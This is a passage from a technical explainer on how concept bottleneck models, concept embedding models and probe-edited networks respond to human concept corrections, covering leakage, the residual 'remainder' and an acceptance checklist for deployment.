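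A bottleneck's structure doesn't guarantee a response to corrections, because g may ignore a concept. Skirzyński and colleagues showed how easily this can go unnoticed. In their robot data, having knees counts against one of the two types. They required g's weight for knees to be zero or higher, which in practice set it to zero. Accuracy before corrections went up, because the concept detector's predictions about knees were only guesses. But correcting every concept then added 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 without the restriction.

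g accepts any list of values, but it extrapolates when given a combination that never occurred in training. A model that follows every correction also follows the wrong ones. In the same robot data, perfect corrections raised the CBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. With a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, accuracy was 88.6% when the expert corrected at most one concept per robot, but only 86.0% when the expert could correct them all. Corrections from a language model that was also right about 80% of the time lowered accuracy to 83.6%, because its mistakes were concentrated on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

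### What an edit leaves in place

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the probe reads edema from the first, and g outputs "finding" when their sum is positive. Two X-rays produce the states (−1, 0) and (−1, −4). The doctor marks edema as present in both, and the edit raises the first number to 2 in each. The sums are now 2 and −2, so only the first prediction changes to "finding", even though both edits changed the edema value as the doctor asked.

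Rearranging the pseudoinverse formula shows how general this is:

z' = W⁺(s − b) + (I − W⁺W)z

The first term depends only on the concept values, as in a CBM. The second is the *remainder*, the part of the original hidden state that no probe reads. For Laguna and colleagues' artificial data, the hidden state has 256 numbers and there are 30 concepts, so the remainder can vary in 226 independent directions.

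If g is a weighted sum, as it was there before the final conversion to a probability, its score also splits into a concept part and a remainder part, and the developer can compare their sizes. Suppose a correction moves the concept part from −1.5 to 1.5, and the remainder part is normally distributed around 0. The correction changes the answer for 87% of inputs if the remainder's standard deviation is 1, but for only 20% if it is 6.

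With the plain distance, the search by Laguna and colleagues leaves a concept reading unchanged if it is already close enough to the corrected value, so inputs don't all end up with the same readings.

### Why not remove the remainder?

A developer could replace the remainder with its average over many inputs. The model would then in effect be a CBM, because its predictions would depend only on the concept values. It would also lose any information the concepts leave out.

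Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured this loss on the animal pictures by cutting the 85 concepts to 9. An ordinary network was 92.5% accurate. A CBM that passes on only zeros and ones reached 68.2%, and a linear classifier given the true values of the nine concepts reached 76.2%. Several species share the same nine values, so exclusivity forces a CBM to give them the same answer.

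The robot results show the same limit. After perfect corrections, the CBM whose concept list omitted some foot types correctly classified 92% of the robots with listed feet and 77% of the others. When the concept set is incomplete, an edited network should therefore also use information outside the concepts rather than rely on the concepts alone, as long as that information doesn't overrule a correction that ought to decide the answer.

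### Ordinary CBMs fall short of the guarantee too

The guarantee applies only when the doctor has set every concept. Usually she sets a few, and the others keep their predicted values, which can carry information beyond the concepts themselves. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that this is a flaw in CBM training, which rewards each concept score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalize it for containing anything else. In the extreme case, a single score could encode the entire image and still meet the training objective.

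The paper's clearest example comes from pictures of simple objects, where the task was to name the object's shape from concepts that predict it poorly. Two CBM variants that restrict what passes from the concepts to the predictor were 24.2% accurate. An ordinary CBM was 99.9% accurate, practically the same as a network with no concepts, so most of its accuracy must have come from leakage. Its concept scores also removed 28% of the uncertainty about a factor missing from the concept list, beyond what the true concepts explained, compared with 35% for the ordinary network's hidden state.

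The proposed remedy, the *minimal CBM*, adds a penalty that pulls each concept's score toward 3 if the concept is present and toward −3 if it is absent. Scores for the same concept value are then similar across images, so a user can correct a concept by setting its score to 3 or −3. With the strongest penalty, the leak about the missing factor fell to zero and accuracy fell to 24.9%, close to what the concepts alone support. Weaker penalties gave the best results from corrections, except on the animal pictures, where all the methods did about equally well. On CIFAR-10, even the strongest penalty reduced the leak only from 18.5% to 17.6%. A developer who keeps h frozen can't use this remedy, because it retrains the part of the network that computes the scores.

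Leakage can make partial corrections unreliable. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports pronounced dips in accuracy midway through a series of corrections on the bird and animal datasets, in CBMs that pass on probabilities and have both parts trained together. The paper attributes the dips to leaky concept values that become unstable when a user corrects groups of concepts in random order.

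The amount of leakage may not be the whole explanation, and the form of the values may matter too. On the birds, these CBMs had a leakage score of 4.69, while otherwise similar CBMs that pass on only zeros and ones scored only slightly lower, at 4.31. Confirming a concept that the model already got right changes nothing in a CBM that passes on zeros and ones, but in one that passes on probabilities it can erase whatever information the original probability carried. The paper's remedy penalizes the information that the concepts carry about the image while preserving their information about the label. It cut the leakage score from 4.69 to about 2.0, and accuracy then rose with each group of corrections.

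Skirzyński and colleagues tested for this dependence by "correcting" each model with its own answers, rounding every predicted probability to 0 or 1. This adds no new information, so a model that uses only the concept values should be unaffected. When a machine had chosen or labeled the concepts, accuracy dropped about as much as it did after corrections to the labeled values. The earlier fall from about 72% to 54% was therefore probably due more to the loss of the original probabilities than to the content of the corrections.

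### Models that still use the image after a correction

A *concept embedding model* (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. It computes the vector from both the concept value and the image, so the vector still contains information from the image after a correction, much as a hidden state does after an edit. CEMs are therefore a useful guide to how edited networks might behave.

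De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *V-CEM*, tested CEMs and CBMs on unfamiliar inputs, which they made by mixing each input with random noise:

x̃ = (1 − θ)x + θε

Here ε is the noise and θ runs from 0 (the original input) to 1 (pure noise). They then corrected a growing share of the concepts each model got wrong. On noisy inputs, the CEM barely responded to corrections, while the CBMs kept responding. The noise had degraded the concept vectors, and corrections could not remove it.

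Their own model, V-CEM, replaces a corrected concept's vector with a fixed vector learned for "present" or "absent". Training pulls the ordinary vectors toward these fixed ones so that g can use both. V-CEM responded to corrections on noisy inputs about as well as the CBMs did. On clean photographs of celebrities, it matched the CEM's accuracy of 64.5%, compared with about 50% for the CBMs.

On clean inputs, however, corrections slightly lowered the CBMs' accuracy on the celebrity photographs and a set of restaurant reviews. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to the CBMs' low concept accuracy of around 80%, but less accurate concepts should benefit more from being replaced with true values, so leakage seems the more likely cause. They also tested only random noise, which is a poor substitute for the differences in patients and machines at a new hospital.

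The robot benchmark results are a second reason for caution about CEMs. With the three machine-made concept sets, correcting every concept changed the CEM's accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The procedure corrects a robot's concepts only if they are likely enough to change the prediction, and for the CEM this was true of only about 5% of robots. Its stability therefore suggests that it made little use of those concepts, not that its corrections were safe. With the right concepts, perfect corrections raised its accuracy from 84.2% to 89.2%, so the same design can respond to corrections when the concepts are good.

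Information from the image didn't protect the CEM against bad corrections either. With the right concepts, the language model's corrections lowered the CEM's accuracy by 2.1 points and the CBM's by 0.9.

### Keeping a wide path responsive

Marcou and colleagues offer the most encouraging evidence for edited networks. Their model adds 20 unlabeled *residual variables* to the concepts, which let other information from the image reach the predictor. Correcting a concept also shifts the residual variables that vary with it, using the same calculation that updates related concepts in the post hoc stochastic CBM. An extra training loss penalizes wrong predictions made after all the concepts are set to their true values, which closely resembles fine-tuning for intervenability.

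On bird photographs with 22 concepts instead of 112, the results before any correction were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 64.8% |
| CBM that passes on only zeros and ones | 47.9% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% |
| Residual model without the extra loss | 64.4% |
| Residual model with the extra loss | 68.2% |

After all the concepts were corrected, the residual model with the extra loss exceeded 90% accuracy. A linear classifier given only the true concepts reached 84.9%, so the model was combining the corrections with other information from the photograph.

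Marcou and colleagues then increased the number of residual variables from 20 to 500. Without the extra loss, corrections barely changed accuracy, although the concept readings improved about as much as before. With the loss, the model responded to corrections about as strongly as it had with 20 variables.

This matters for edited networks because their remainder also lets a lot of information bypass the concepts. An ordinary network has not been trained to respond to corrections, and its failure on the chest X-rays resembles that of the 500-variable model. The success of the extra loss suggests that fine-tuning g can keep corrections effective without discarding the remainder. But Marcou and colleagues trained their whole model with concept labels, ran each experiment only three times, and used datasets where all images of a species share the same labels. They did not test false values or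 unfamiliar inputs.

### Which tests edited networks have faced

The evidence for black-box networks edited through probes covers response far better than the other properties:

| Test | What it showed in concept-based models | Has anyone run it on probe-edited networks? |
|---|---|---|
| True corrections on familiar inputs | Usually helpful, with some dips and losses | Yes, on seven datasets |
| Incomplete concept set | A path around the concepts restores accuracy | Yes, on artificial data with 90 hidden concepts |
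| Same concept values on different inputs | Identical predictions in a CBM, by construction | Apparently not |
| The model's own answers, rounded | Large losses with machine-made concepts | Apparently not |
| False values | Mistakes can cancel the benefit | Only as single examples, such as turning a grizzly bear into a polar bear |
| Noisy inputs | CBMs respond, CEMs barely do | Apparently not |

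*There Was Never a Bottleneck* measured leakage in ordinary networks but did not edit them. For noisy inputs, an edited network will probably behave more like a CEM than a CBM. The search can still correct the probe's reading, but g must also use the remainder, which comes from the noisy image. Fine-tuning on clean images does not train g to handle such a remainder.

The chest X-rays allow a simple test of whether the remainder overrides corrections. Any of the 12 conditions makes the right answer "finding", so a developer can take X-rays with no findings, falsely mark a fracture as present, and measure the *override rate*, which is how often the network still answers "no finding". A CBM that has learned the rule has an override rate of zero. A high rate shows that a doctor can't rely on an edited network, but a low rate doesn't prove that the network has learned what a fracture is, since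 g may only have learned to detect edits.

For most targets, no single concept determines the answer. In these cases, the developer can give many images the same full list of concept values, change one concept, and compare how much the prediction changes with how much predictions already varied between images before the change.

### An acceptance checklist

Before anyone relies on the edits, the developer should agree on the limits for each check with the people who will use the edits, and then test on data that was not used to train the probe, choose λ or fine-tune g. Rare failures are easy to miss with too few cases. Even if 300 cases produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%.

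| What must hold | Measurement | Reason to reject |
|---|---|---|
| The probe reads the concept | AUROC for each concept, on images where related concepts are balanced | Close to 0.5, or much lower than on ordinary images |
| Corrections improve predictions | Fall in the target loss, and wrong answers fixed against right answers spoiled | Random or wrong-concept edits of the same length do as well |
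| A user can stop at any point | Largest rise in loss along many random orders of correction | Partial corrections often leave the loss above its starting value |
| Confirming a right reading is safe | Accuracy after entering the probe's own answers as 0 or 1 | A clear drop |
| The remainder doesn't overrule the user | Override rate, or the effect of one concept against the spread between images | Corrections that should decide the answer often fail to |
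| False values work as well as true ones | Share of predictions that move the expected way when a right reading is reversed | Much lower than for true corrections |
| Other concepts change only as they should | Adjusted selectivity for each pair of concepts, from validation probes | Any important pair scores badly, even if the average is high |
| Training determines the answer | Agreement on edited states between copies of g trained from different starting points | Much less agreement than on natural states |
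| Corrections work on unfamiliar inputs | Fall in loss and override rate on images from another hospital, and on noisy images | The benefit disappears |
| Users' mistakes don't cancel the benefit | Accuracy with real users' corrections, on cases with known outcomes | No better than without corrections |

If a single concept fails, the developer can remove it from the interface and keep the rest. If the override rate is high across many concepts, she should fine-tune g, or use a post hoc CBM if the concepts capture nearly everything the target depends on. Changing the probe, λ or g alters the edits or the response to them, so she has to rerun the affected checks.
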